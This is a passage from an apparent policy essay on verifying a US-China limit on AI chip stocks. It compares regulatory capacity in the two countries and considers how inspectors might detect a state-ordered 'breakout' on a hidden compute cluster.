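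China's civilian nuclear industry is a better model. Its regulators answer to the Party, but they have technical expertise and work alongside international inspectors. AI regulators don't have that experience. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that both countries divide authority over AI among many agencies, and that those with authority lack the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models. Counting chips requires less expertise than judging models, so either government could enforce a stock limit at home more easily than detailed rules about training.

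Capable regulators could stop companies and local officials from cheating, but no Chinese regulator could stop a breakout that the Party leadership had ordered. Foreign inspectors would have to detect that kind of breakout, and they might find a hidden cluster without learning who was responsible. If Washington had many months to respond, it could first ask Beijing to investigate and shut the cluster down. If Chinese inspectors found an unexplained run at Colossus 2, Beijing would have much less time to learn whether SpaceX was acting alone or on the president's orders.
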